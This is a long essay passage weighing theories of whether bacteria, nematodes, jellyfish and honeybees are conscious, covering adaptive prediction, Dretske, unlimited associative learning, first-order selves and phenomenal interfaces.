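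The researchers then reversed the natural pattern, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did. In fewer than a hundred generations, the link between warmth and the low-oxygen response became much weaker. This is good evidence that the link was an adaptation to the usual order of events rather than an unavoidable side effect of the cell's chemistry.

In *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, Mitchell (2009) points out that the link between heat and low oxygen worked in both directions, since a fall in oxygen also switched on genes for coping with heat. Mitchell looked for a one-way link, like the one between Pavlov's bell and the meat that followed it. In the gut, *E. coli* encounters the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Mitchell found that lactose switched on the genes for digesting maltose to roughly a third of their full response, while maltose had no effect on the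 lactose genes.

The preparation helps a little. Cells that had spent three hours with lactose grew slightly better on maltose than cells that hadn't. The sugars galactose and sucrose gave no such advantage, and earlier exposure to maltose didn't help cells grow on lactose. Mitchell also built a mathematical model that weighed the benefit of preparing early against the drawback of making proteins before the cell needs them. For delays between the two sugars like those in the gut, it predicted a partial response, as Mitchell had found.

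After three lines of *E. coli* had lived for 500 generations with plenty of lactose and no maltose, lactose activated the maltose genes much less in all three, though they could still digest maltose normally. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, describe this as the loss of a conditioned response, much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer brings food.

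Selection can also create new links of this kind, though not always. Mitchell spent three months trying to evolve *E. coli* that would treat maltose as a warning of heat, but the bacteria only became more resistant to heat. *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) reports more success with yeast. The researchers repeatedly gave the yeast a harmless dose of caffeine followed by a toxin, and within 50 to 150 generations it had evolved to prepare for the toxin when it sensed caffeine. This is close to a psychologist pairing a tone with a shock, because caffeine isn't naturally a sign of that toxin.

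Yet none of these studies shows that an individual cell learned the link. An *E. coli* cell meeting lactose for the first time switches on its maltose genes even if it has never met maltose. In the lines without maltose, a cell that inherited the full response would presumably have gone on making useless proteins until it divided. The response weakened as cells that made fewer of these proteins left more descendants. Pavlov's dog, by contrast, learned the link during its own life and could unlearn it. The Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* describes the question as whether natural selection can act as a "teacher". If it can, it improves the population only because weaker cells leave fewer descendants.

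### Trials inside and outside the organism

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett distinguishes creatures by how they come to behave well. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed responses, and selection favours those whose responses happen to suit their surroundings. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different responses and repeat the ones that bring rewards. A Skinnerian creature can therefore replace a bad response if it survives the mistake, while a Darwinian creature is stuck with the responses it was born with.

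Both processes involve variation and selection, so the objection can't simply be that selection is the wrong kind of process for learning. *Evolution Within the Body* makes this clear with the immune system. The body produces a great variety of antibodies, and when one of them happens to fit a germ, the body makes many copies of it. This is Darwinian selection, yet we can reasonably say that the person's immune system has learned to recognise the germ, because all of it happened in one body. The difference between selection in a lineage and learning in an individual lies mostly in where the variation and selection take place and what they change:

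| | Selection in a lineage | Learning in an individual |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The share of each type in the population | How one organism responds |
| What carries the record | Genes passed to descendants | Physical changes within one body |
| How long it takes | Often dozens of generations or more | Often minutes or days |
| When the useful change arises | Before the test that favours it | After the evidence, and because of it |
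| Who meets the evidence | Ancestors and their competitors | The organism whose response changes |

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria become resistant to a virus before or after they are exposed to it. They grew many separate cultures of *E. coli* and then exposed each to a virus that kills the bacteria. If the virus had caused the resistance, each culture should have had a similar number of resistant cells. But most had few or none, while some had a great many. This is what we would expect if the mutations had occurred by chance during growth, sometimes early enough to leave many resistant descendants, so the survivors hadn't learned their resistance from the virus.

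Selection is also much slower than sensing by a single cell. In the flask example, the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen cell is type A or type B falls from one bit to about 0.08 of a bit over 49 generations. At 20 minutes a generation, which is fast even for *E. coli*, this takes about 16 hours. A single cell gathering 0.01 bits per second about a chemical gradient gets the same amount of information in about a minute and a half.

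The defender's strongest reply is that bacteria reproduce by dividing in two, so a living cell is physically continuous with ancestors that faced all these tests. Perhaps a line of cells is one long-lived subject that encounters both the evidence and the result. But the ancestors of today's type A cells didn't become type A by surviving. The evidence that A is better lies in the ratio of A to B, and no A cell contains any trace of that ratio, since the cell would be the same if type B had done better.

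Some bacteria acquire a heritable record within their own lifetimes by cutting out a piece of an invading virus's DNA and storing it in their own, which helps them and their descendants recognise the virus later. This is the CRISPR system, which biologists have adapted for editing genes. The change follows the evidence and occurs in the cell that encountered it, so the third step of the objection isn't true of every useful response in bacteria. But this response resembles immunity more than conditioning, and people don't feel their immune systems learning.

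### Dretske on why it matters who learned

The objection still needs a reason to think that learning by the individual matters. The philosopher Fred Dretske offers one in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), though it concerns beliefs. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with the glass breaking. Dretske wanted to know when the meaning of a state inside an animal does help to explain what the animal does.

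Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone flips a switch and a light comes on, the flip is the triggering cause. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why that switch controls the light and not the fan. In an animal, the structuring cause explains why a certain inner state leads to one movement and not another.

Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, because pressing then brings food. The tone produces a state in the rat's brain that indicates food is available. At first this state doesn't make the rat press. But pressing while in this state brings food, which strengthens the connection between the state and pressing. The connection therefore exists because of what the state indicates, and the state's meaning helps explain the rat's behaviour.

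Dretske thinks inherited behaviour is different. Some moths dive when they hear a bat's ultrasonic calls. The nerve signal that makes a moth dive indicates a bat, but the moth's genes built the connection between the signal and the dive, so it would be there even if the moth had never been near a bat. Such signals indicated bats in the past, which explains why moths with this wiring are common, but Dretske thinks it doesn't explain why a particular moth has it.

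Elliott Sober, another philosopher, had illustrated this distinction with a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but it doesn't explain why any particular child can, because each child learned to read through lessons.

Karen Neander argued in reply that selection can help to explain an individual's traits when they build up over many generations. Suppose a second mutation in the flask is equally likely to occur in any cell but useful only in type A cells. The chance that it occurs in an A cell is 50 percent at the start and 99 percent after 49 generations, so selection among the ancestors helps to explain why a later cell has both features. This weakens the classroom comparison, but it doesn't make inherited wiring much like the rat's learned wiring. Selection made it more likely that a cell with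 this wiring would come into existence, whereas learning changed a rat that already existed.

Dretske's argument suggests that the meaning of *E. coli*'s receptor signals doesn't explain why the bacterium swims toward aspartate. If so, the bacterium has no beliefs or reasons, but few people thought it did. The argument doesn't show that the bacterium has no experience.

This gap is especially clear in Dretske's later book, *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), where the function that makes a state a sensory experience comes from evolution, while the functions of thoughts and beliefs come from learning. The eyes and the visual parts of the brain have the inherited job of supplying information about colour, so a child doesn't have to learn anything for red to look a certain way. But the child does have to learn to recognise a red thing as a ripe tomato.

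Dretske therefore doesn't support the claim that a response must be learned to be felt. But he counts a state with an inherited sensory function as an experience only if it also supplies information to a system that can learn to use that information for its own purposes. The bacterium's methylation level may have an inherited function, but it feeds directly into motor control. If nothing else in the cell can learn to use the information it carries, the bacterium has no experience on Dretske's account.

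### Tye on plants and caterpillars

Tye uses learning to exclude simple organisms in a similar way. In Tye's theory, an experience must be poised to affect beliefs and desires. Tye argues that plants have neither, because their behaviour is inflexible and determined by their genes. A Venus flytrap closes on an insect, but it doesn't form new beliefs about insects and act on them. So in Tye's theory, the plant feels nothing.

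The caterpillars that the biologist Jacques Loeb described in 1890 show the sort of rigidity Tye has in mind. When they wake in spring, they crawl toward the light, which usually takes them to the fresh leaves at the tops of branches. When Loeb put hungry caterpillars in a tube with the light at one end and leaves at the other, they stayed by the light and starved.

Tye's test depends on what organisms can do, and some of the facts about that are less certain than they were. Tye excludes paramecia, but the best experiment on them suggests that they can learn to react to a tone. *Stentor*, another single cell, certainly habituates to taps. Tye could reply that a habituated cell has no beliefs, which is probably right, but then the test is for belief, and learning is only evidence of it. A creature with a rich set of inherited beliefs could pass the test without having learned any of them.

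### Two identical swimmers

Comparing two schematic swimmers shows more directly whether a learned history could matter. Both are of the improved kind that can associate a flash with a shock by means of a third stored number, and they turn away at a flash if that number is above 0.6. The first swimmer, the learner, began life with the number at 0, and two pairings of flash and shock raised it to 0.75. The second, the heir, has never met a flash or a shock. It began life with the number at 0.75 because flashes usually came before shocks in its ancestors' pond, and swimmers that started with a high number left more descendants.

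Suppose the two are now identical down to the last molecule. When a flash comes, both turn away. If only systems that have learned can be conscious, the learner may have some experience at the flash, but the heir has none.

This is hard to believe, because the same things are happening inside both swimmers, and nothing about them now could reveal which is which. If the learner has a feeling that helps make it turn, the heir turns in exactly the same way without it, so it is hard to see what the feeling contributes.

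The next shock, which raises both numbers from 0.75 to 0.875, creates a further problem for the view. The heir has now learned something, so on this view it becomes eligible for experience for the first time. But the learner has gone through exactly the same physical change, and this was only its third lesson. It would be very strange if the change could switch on experience in one swimmer and do nothing comparable in the other.

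Some differences do depend entirely on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because the central bank didn't issue it, and that matters because of how people and institutions treat a banknote's origin. Consciousness might depend on history too, but whether something hurts seems to depend on what is going on in the creature at the time.

Dretske accepts that history matters even in a more extreme case, which Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of a person. The copy walks and talks as the person did, but it has no past. In *Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske concludes that the copy has no experiences, because none of its states has acquired the function of indicating anything. Many philosophers think this conclusion is a good reason to reject his theory.

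Even so, Dretske's theory wouldn't distinguish between the two swimmers, because the heir, unlike the copy in the swamp, has an evolutionary past that could give its sensors their functions. Someone who says that the learner is conscious and the heir isn't must go further than Dretske and claim that only an individual's own history counts. The example gives us good reason to reject that claim.

### The capacity to learn

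Human newborns are also a problem for any view on which a response must be learned to be felt. A baby cries when a nurse pricks its heel for a blood test, without having learned to, and most people think the prick hurts. A defender of the objection can reply that the baby can learn many other things. That suggests a better version of the first step, which is that a system is conscious only if it can learn, whether or not it has done so yet.

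This version treats the two swimmers alike, because both have the rule for updating the third number. It excludes the original swimmer, which had no such rule. It may also exclude *E. coli*, depending on whether methylation, which adjusts the cell's responses for only seconds or minutes, counts as learning, and on whether a single bacterium could learn in some way that nobody has yet demonstrated.

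But requiring the capacity to learn raises a milder form of the same problem. Imagine a third swimmer identical to the heir, except that its third number is stuck at 0.75. A flash comes and all three swimmers turn away. The updating rule plays no part in that turn, because it operates only after a flash, when a shock comes or fails to come. If the capacity to learn were necessary for consciousness, the heir could feel something at the flash but the stuck swimmer could not, even though the same processes made both turn.

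Sedation gives a partial human parallel. Patients given midazolam can be awake enough during a medical procedure to answer questions and report pain, yet be unable to remember it later. Hardly anyone would conclude that they felt nothing, although the drug badly impairs their ability to form lasting memories of events. Midazolam doesn't stop every form of learning, so these patients don't refute the learning requirement, but they make it less plausible that experience at a given moment depends on being able to store it.

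The capacity to learn is a better marker of consciousness. In animals we know well, it usually comes with a nervous system that combines information from several senses and uses it for several purposes, and any of those features may matter for experience. The more easily a system without them could learn, the weaker the marker is. McGregor, Vasas and colleagues evolved simulated chemical networks and found a variety of simple ones that could learn associations. The simplest needed only one core chemical reaction. They see little reason why evolution would have trouble producing such a network in a cell.

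If so, one reaction could make the difference between a bacterium that can learn an association and one that can't. That reaction might make only the first one conscious, but it would be a surprisingly small difference to have that effect. Anyone who thinks learning is important to consciousness has good reason to ask for a more demanding kind of learning than this.

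## Where stricter proposals draw the line

A nerve cluster cut from a box jellyfish can learn a simple association, and so can a simplified model of a swimmer that stores three numbers. Some researchers who think learning matters to consciousness have therefore looked for a more demanding kind of learning that only conscious animals would have. Others look at how an animal keeps track of itself as it moves, or at how its brain is built.

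### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka developed the idea of unlimited associative learning (UAL) over about twenty years. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give it five features:

1. The animal can learn about a compound of several features, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a particular smell.
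2. It can learn about something new, which triggers no reflex and has no earlier link to reward or punishment.
3. It can build one association on another, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. If a light has come to signal food, a tone that comes before the light can come to signal food too.
4. It can learn even when the signal ends before the reward or punishment arrives. This is trace conditioning.
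5. It can quickly change how much it values something, as rats do when a food has made them ill.

Suppose a blue light alone means a shock and a tone alone means a shock, but the two together mean food. An animal that stores a separate value for each signal and adds them up can't learn this, because two bad signals add up to something worse. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, use a case of this form to illustrate learning about a whole and not just its parts. The schematic swimmer, which has one number per signal, would fail. An extra number could cover that one combination, but 20 features that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations. The learning is "unlimited" in that an animal could never form all the associations open to it in one lifetime.

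Birch and colleagues take their argument from research on the origin of life. Biologists don't agree on what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that are together enough for it, including a boundary, metabolism and reproduction. The chemist Tibor Gánti, and later the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, proposed unlimited heredity as a single sign that a system has them all. Unlimited heredity is the ability to pass on an open-ended range of variations, as DNA does, and nothing could do this for long without those capacities. So researchers can use it to identify life, or something that depends on life, without having to define life.

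UAL is supposed to do the same job for consciousness. Birch and colleagues list eight hallmarks that they think are together enough for experience, and argue that an animal needs at least a basic form of each to learn in this way:

| Hallmark | Rough meaning | Why UAL needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility | Information from the senses, memory and evaluation comes together and goes back out to all of them | To combine several senses |
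| Binding | The animal perceives a blue box, not blueness and boxness | To form compounds |
| Selective attention | Some things stand out and others fade | To pick a compound out from its background |
| Intentionality | The animal represents the world and its own body | To store what goes with what |
| Integration over time | Information lasts from one moment to the next | To learn chains of associations |
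| An evaluative system | Things count as good or bad | To learn from reward and punishment |
| Agency and embodiment | The animal selects actions and has a body to carry them out | To learn what its actions lead to |
| Self/other distinction | The animal tells its own effects from outside events | To avoid confusing the two when it learns |

They claim only that the eight together are enough for consciousness in living organisms, given the actual laws of nature, not that any of them is necessary. Even a panpsychist could agree, while thinking that consciousness requires far less. This is why UAL can show which animals are conscious but not which aren't. An animal without it may still have all eight hallmarks, or may be conscious with fewer. In their 2016 paper, Bronfman and colleagues had called a similar list of seven properties individually necessary as well as jointly sufficient. That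 stronger claim would let them exclude animals, but it would also need much more evidence.

Viruses have unlimited heredity without clearly being alive, but only because they have living hosts. Birch and colleagues make a similar argument about AI systems. If engineers built one with unlimited associative learning (UAL) but few of the hallmarks of consciousness, it would have that ability only because conscious designers gave it, so it wouldn't count against UAL as a sign of consciousness in animals that evolved.

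Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates have UAL, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. If so, it probably evolved three times, beginning in the Cambrian more than 480 million years ago. Direct evidence is patchy. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have shown several of the abilities, but Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli. Honeybees can learn about new visual compounds and build one smell association on another. They also seem capable of trace conditioning with smells, though it is hard to be sure a smell has gone before the reward arrives.

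Ginsburg and Jablonka also conjecture that nematodes and the sea slug *Aplysia* lack UAL. The experiments on box jellyfish and sea anemones tested only simple associations, so they don't show that these animals have UAL.

### Objections to the marker

The claim that UAL requires consciousness can be tested in people. They shouldn't be able to use a stimulus they aren't aware of for this kind of learning, though simpler conditioning may still work. Trace conditioning is the most studied case. In a 1998 experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, a tone sounded and stopped, and then a puff of air hit the person's eye. Only people who noticed that the tone came before the puff learned to blink at the tone.

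However, a 2012 study found a form of trace conditioning in people who were asleep. This isn't decisive, because sleepers can have experiences, but it makes a failure to report awareness weaker evidence than the original experiment suggested. Gottlieb (2024) makes this point as part of a broader attack on UAL in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*.

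Gottlieb argues against the hope that people with different theories of consciousness could all accept the same marker. Trace conditioning plausibly requires an animal to hold the signal in working memory. According to global workspace theory, a perception is conscious because it enters a system like this, which shares information widely across the brain. On that theory, and on a close relative of it, trace conditioning is good evidence of experience. On recurrent processing theory, however, a visual perception becomes conscious when signals loop back within the visual areas, whether or not they spread any further. On higher-order theories, the animal must also be aware of its own mental state. A fruit fly can learn across a gap of 20 seconds, but there's no sign that it represents itself as seeing anything. Gottlieb goes through several other theories and finds only a handful on which trace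 conditioning is clearly evidence of experience.

Much of Gottlieb's argument depends on the view, taken from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, that evidence needs an explanatory connection to what it supports. A man who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills almost certainly isn't pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason, so on this view his taking them isn't evidence that he isn't pregnant. Gottlieb therefore asks whether, on each theory, consciousness and access to working memory explain each other.

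That is too strict if it means that one must explain the other. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm because low pressure explains both, even though neither explains the other. Trace conditioning could be evidence in the same way if some brain process produces both the learning and the experience. Gottlieb answers a similar reply by saying that several major theories don't tie consciousness to any particular brain process. But recurrent processing theory does, and the looping signals it requires may be what an animal needs to perceive a new compound. Gottlieb's argument is about trace conditioning, and he extends it to the rest of UAL because the abilities are supposed to share mechanisms, but the extension is weakest for compounds.

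In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) reply to the nine commentaries on the 2020 paper that appeared before Gottlieb's. Some were by higher-order theorists, who say that the list leaves out the essential ingredient. Birch and colleagues ask what happens when someone sees a blue sky but thinks "I am seeing red". If the experience is blue, the thought seems to contribute nothing. If it is red, our experiences could be only as detailed as our thoughts, yet people can see far more shades than they have concepts for. This is a problem for theories on which the thought determines what the experience is like, but not for all higher-order theories. On Hakwan Lau's version, for example, the higher-order state only marks a perception as reliable.

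Carruthers and Christopher Masciari raise a more difficult objection. People have all eight hallmarks in an elaborate form, so agreement that people are conscious doesn't show how basic the hallmarks can be and still be sufficient for consciousness. Birch and colleagues answer that a being can lack language, planning, inner speech and the ability to read other minds and still be conscious. People who have recovered from a loss of language do report having been conscious during it. But their brains still had tens of billions of neurons, while a fruit fly's has about 140,000. The argument requires the hallmarks to be sufficient in the form a fly has them, and the human cases can't show that. *E. coli* arguably has a very basic form of evaluation and of agency, so "some basic form" can't mean just any form.

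Birch and colleagues also say that nobody has shown all the abilities that make up UAL working together without awareness. If someone did, it would be much stronger evidence against their proposal than the sleep study.

Other commentators thought the framework focused too much on learning. Godfrey-Smith wanted more on how a moving animal responds from moment to moment, especially how it distinguishes sensations it causes from those it doesn't. Birch and colleagues include this ability among the hallmarks, but some theorists think experience begins with it.

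### Telling one's own effects from the world's

When people turn their heads, the image of the room sweeps across their eyes, but the room seems to stay still. If they press gently on the side of one eyeball, the room seems to jump. The brain predicts the effects of its own commands to the neck and eyes, but a finger on the eyeball bypasses those commands. Biologists call self-caused sensory change reafference.

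Bennett and colleagues explain why an animal needs to distinguish changes it causes from changes it only observes. Suppose Bob has seen Alice wear a raincoat only when it rains, and has seen rain only when Alice wears one. If he wants rain and can't tell "Alice put on a coat" from "I made Alice put on a coat", he may force her into the coat, expecting rain to follow. To avoid this mistake, he needs an internal label that marks only the changes he caused.

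Bennett and colleagues call such a label a causal identity. An organism can have one for itself, for another animal or for a kind of thing, such as coffee. The most general label that applies to everything the organism does is its first-order self. Since this self accompanies all the organism's actions, they identify it with what it is like to be that organism.

They then arrange the world in stages, starting with inert things such as rocks. At stage one, natural selection has hard-coded the organism's responses, as in a single-celled protozoan. Stage two adds learning, as in the box jellyfish and the nematode, but these animals have no self to which anything could appear. Experience begins at stage three, in animals such as the housefly, which has to know whether it moved or its surroundings did. Animals at stage four, such as cats, dogs and ravens, also keep track of how they look to others.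 A raven that knows another raven is watching may pretend to hide food in one place and then move it. Stage five, which includes people, adds the sense of a self that lasts over time.

A bacterium is drawn to glucose, but Bennett and colleagues think it has no category for glucose, sweetness or hunger. To have one, it would need enough distinct internal states to represent the category, and the category would need to help it survive. They think a single cell meets neither condition. It has only a "one dimensional" valence, a pull or a push with nothing in the cell that represents its source. Larger collections of cells have many competing pulls, and the patterns among them can differ even when their overall strength is the same, so hunger could feel different from thirst.

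*E. coli* fits this one-dimensional description quite well, since its receptors and energy sensors all act on the same motors through the same proteins. But in a footnote added in version 6 of the paper (March 2026), Bennett and colleagues call the description debatable, because even single cells have complex parts that interact. They also allow a causal identity to be hard-wired, so on their view a creature born with the right categories could be conscious before it had learned anything. Since they don't require the bacterium to have learned its response, theirs isn't really a version of the objection from learning.

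*E. coli* doesn't seem to distinguish changes caused by its own movement from changes in its surroundings. When Berg and Brown raised the concentration of an attractant everywhere at once, its runs grew longer, as they do when it swims toward food. A creature that could tell the difference would have had no reason to respond. But the bacterium rarely needs to tell the difference, since concentrations in its natural surroundings usually change because it has moved.

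The nematode is a harder case for this theory. According to Bronfman and colleagues, nematodes and sea slugs send a copy of a movement command to their sensory nerves, which cancels the reflex the movement would otherwise set off. If telling self-caused changes from external ones were enough for experience, these animals would have it too. Bennett and colleagues could reply that cancelling one reflex isn't the same as having a label that covers everything the animal does. This distinction is reasonable, but it moves the line from reafference itself to a particular way of handling it.

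Simple forms of reafference also need little machinery. Suppose the schematic swimmer has a light sensor that reads 20, and it stores the usual drop in the reading after a turn, which is 10. If the reading after a turn is 10, the swimmer ignores the drop. If the reading is 4, something else has blocked the light, and the swimmer flees. One more stored number lets it distinguish its own shadow from a predator's, but hardly anyone would think that this number gave it experience.

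Bennett and colleagues also appear to contradict themselves about simple organisms. In version 5 of the paper, they write that "All living systems experience the world through their bodies" and that there is something it is like to do so in that basic way. In a later section, they deny that there is anything it is like to be a jellyfish or a nematode, though both are living systems. Version 5 offers a possible way to reconcile these claims by distinguishing experience as bodily exploration of the world from experience with phenomenal content, which they say depends on the first kind. But "something it is like" is the standard phrase for phenomenal content. Version 6 keeps both claims and drops the sentence that drew the distinction. In its conclusion, they write that organisms become phenomenally conscious when they construct a first-order self, so the denial seems to be their considered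 view.

### A model of the animal in space

The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein reached a similar conclusion by studying insect brains. They started from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that human experience depends on structures beneath the cortex, which combine information about the body's needs, its movements and its surroundings. In 2016, they argued that parts of the insect brain do the same job. Their criterion was an integrated model of the animal moving in space. The review *The exploration of consciousness in insects* also mentions the idea that consciousness may have evolved from building a unified simulation of the organism in its environment.

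In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) now describe the criterion in terms of the problem that such a model solves. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. The value of each option depends on her own hunger and on what the colony lacks, and she gets her reward only when she returns. To choose well, she has to combine information from different senses, her own condition and her memories in a common framework. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface. It produces a list of possible actions and gives each action a separate expected value for each of the bee's needs.

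Keeping the values separate matters because a simple weighted sum can favor the wrong option. Suppose the colony needs at least 3 units each of nectar and pollen and has time for one trip before it rains. One trip would bring 10 units of nectar and no pollen, another 10 of pollen and no nectar, and a third 4 of each. If the weights for nectar and pollen add up to 1, the third trip always scores 4, and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. The third trip is the only one that meets the colony's needs, but it never scores highest, whatever the weights.

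In insects, two brain regions are mainly responsible for a view of the world "from here", in which things matter to the animal. The central complex corrects for the insect's own movement and holds a heading, even after the insect briefly loses sight of its landmark. The mushroom bodies store what the insect has learned about the value of things and adjust it to the insect's condition, so a smell linked with food attracts a fruit fly only if the fly is hungry. Klein and Barron don't think such a view requires a detailed mental picture or any thought about oneself.

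They assume that a certain kind of brain structure is enough for consciousness and ask what it does, without trying to show that this processing must come with experience. They compare their approach to that of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who worked out how genes are linked by assuming that chromosomes had something to do with inheritance, long before anyone knew how. According to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, they set aside scepticism about animal consciousness. That's a fair way to do research on insects, but it means their theory can't persuade someone who doubts that insects feel anything.

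Klein and Barron also use the theory to exclude organisms. They think it unlikely that slime moulds, pea plants and room-cleaning robots have a phenomenal interface, even if we can describe these things as moving, locating themselves and mapping the world, because what counts is how a system does this. They suggest that bacteria and simple worms may need little correction for their own movement when they follow a chemical gradient, whereas an eye that forms images is useless without such correction. But even if a phenomenal interface is enough for experience, an organism without one could still be conscious in some other way. To exclude that organism, Klein and Barron also need the claim that nothing simpler is enough, and they give much less support for it.

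The box jellyfish, which they don't discuss, is an interesting test case. It has image-forming eyes and learns how far to stay from the things it sees. Part of its visual system works mechanically, since a heavy crystal in each rhopalium keeps the upper lens eye pointing at the surface however the animal tilts. Its control is spread over four clusters, so it doesn't obviously have one common framework for choosing what to do.

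### Feinberg and Mallatt's neural criteria

Feinberg, a psychiatrist, and Mallatt, a biologist, start from anatomy. In their 2016 book, *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness*, they look for the features that nervous systems need to produce mental images. These include attention, memory, elaborate sense organs, several levels of processing between the senses and the muscles, and two-way connections between the levels. They put particular weight on maps, in which neighbouring nerve cells respond to neighbouring points in the world or on the body, as they do in the visual parts of our brains.

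They use different evidence for feelings such as pain and pleasure, because these don't have the layout of an image. They look mainly at behaviour, such as learning a new action from its good or bad results, weighing a benefit against a drawback, or seeking out painkillers when injured. They conclude that all vertebrates, all arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives are conscious. Their list is close to Ginsburg and Jablonka's, and they also place the origin of consciousness in the Cambrian.

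Mallatt urged Birch and colleagues to add a negative marker, so that an animal without integrated maps of the world and its own body wouldn't be a serious candidate for consciousness. They agree that maps are important but declined, because they don't want to conclude that an animal lacks experience just because it lacks one feature. Birch and colleagues have the stronger argument, since smell has no obvious spatial layout, and they point out that an animal could have experiences of smell and touch without a three-dimensional model of its surroundings. Maps are good evidence of experience with a spatial layout, but their absence is evidence only against that kind of experience.

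### The case for the nematode

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a nematode about a millimetre long, and biologists have mapped all 302 of its neurons. It can learn to approach or avoid a smell. Hungry worms are more likely than well-fed ones to cross a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which draws water out of their bodies, to reach the smell of food. Morphine weakens their escape response to harmful heat.

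In a 2024 paper with *"All animals are conscious"* in its title, the philosopher Kristin Andrews pointed out that researchers treat findings like these as markers of consciousness in crabs and octopuses. We can therefore accept that the worm is conscious, reject those markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. Andrews chose the last option and proposed that scientists work from the hypothesis that all animals are conscious, because this would encourage the research needed for a good theory.

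The worm's small number of neurons doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A single jellyfish rhopalium has about three times as many, yet few people would say a severed one still feels anything. But the markers are weaker evidence in the worm than in the octopus. A bacterium such as *Azospirillum* also changes what it pursues according to its energy supply, and morphine could act on a worm's nerves without relieving any pain. An octopus also has a large brain and learns flexibly, which makes it more plausible that these findings have the same explanation as in mammals.

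Klein and Barron acknowledge that the worm combines information, since food cues attract it less after it has eaten and its different drives inhibit one another. They exclude it because the drives seem to run side by side and never enter a common framework. They infer that the worm can only add up weighted values, which would make it fail in cases like the bee's trip before the rain. But mutual inhibition isn't simple addition, so their inference needs to be tested by experiment. Bennett and colleagues cite the more direct finding that starved worms move about more, but at random, while a bee or an ant can return to food it found earlier.

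### The verdicts side by side

The table below applies each theory to five organisms. "Silent" means the theory doesn't settle whether the organism is conscious. Entries marked "inferred" follow from the theory's criteria, because its authors haven't given a verdict on that organism or on a group that contains it.

| Theory | Bacterium | *Stentor* | Box jellyfish | Nematode | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
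| Cellular Basis of Consciousness | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Unlimited associative learning | Silent | Silent (inferred) | Silent (inferred) | Silent | Conscious |
| First-order self (Bennett and colleagues) | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious | Conscious (inferred) |
| Phenomenal interface (Klein and Barron) | Not conscious (inferred) | Not conscious (inferred) | Not conscious (inferred) | Not conscious | Conscious |
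| Neural criteria (Feinberg and Mallatt) | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious (inferred) | Not conscious (inferred) | Conscious |

Birch and colleagues call the honeybee's UAL a credible conjecture rather than an established fact. The inference about the jellyfish under Klein and Barron's theory is the least certain, because of the animal's eyes.

All five theories agree about the honeybee, but their agreement doesn't amount to five independent pieces of evidence. UAL, Klein and Barron's theory and Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria all start from features of people and other vertebrates. Searching for the same features elsewhere unsurprisingly finds them in the invertebrates with the most elaborate brains. Bennett and colleagues derive the first-order self from mathematical premises, but they take their housefly example from researchers who include Barron and Klein. The table also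 leaves out theories with stricter requirements. Gottlieb thinks it extremely unlikely that higher-order theories would count fruit flies as conscious, and the same is presumably true of bees.

### Gradualism

Bennett and colleagues describe experience as a continuum, but they think a first-order self clearly separates what is conscious from what isn't. Godfrey-Smith doubts that evolution produced such a clean separation. Nervous systems, senses and the control of movement developed in small steps, and on his view experience did too. Some animals would then be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not conscious, even if we had full information about them.

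Gradualism offers an answer to Reber's dilemma about the first animal with feelings, whose parents would have had none. If it is right, there was no such first animal, just as no generation of Latin speakers had children who spoke Italian.

A borderline case of experience would be a creature about which "it has experience" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, much as a virus is neither clearly alive nor clearly not. Many philosophers find such a case impossible to imagine. Even a faint pain is a pain, and it seems that there must either be something it is like to be a creature or not. Tye has used this thought in more recent work to argue that the basic ingredient of consciousness can't have emerged gradually and must already exist in the smallest particles. Birch and colleagues suggest picturing consciousness as a dimmer switch instead of a light bulb, but this doesn't show what a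 borderline case would be, because even the dimmest setting represents some experience.

Failing to imagine borderline consciousness is weak evidence that it can't happen. The experiences we can imagine or remember are all definite, since we could hardly remember a state that was only arguably an experience. Gradual evolution is a better reason to expect borderline cases, but it isn't conclusive, because gradual changes can have abrupt effects, as when water cools steadily and then freezes.

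If gradualism is true, nobody will find an exact line, and some disputes about where it lies may have no answer. But gradualism doesn't imply that a bacterium has a little experience, just as one grain of sand isn't a very small heap. Godfrey-Smith himself sees no sign of feeling in what bacteria do. A gradualist can hold that bacteria are clearly not conscious, honeybees clearly are, and nematodes are somewhere in between.

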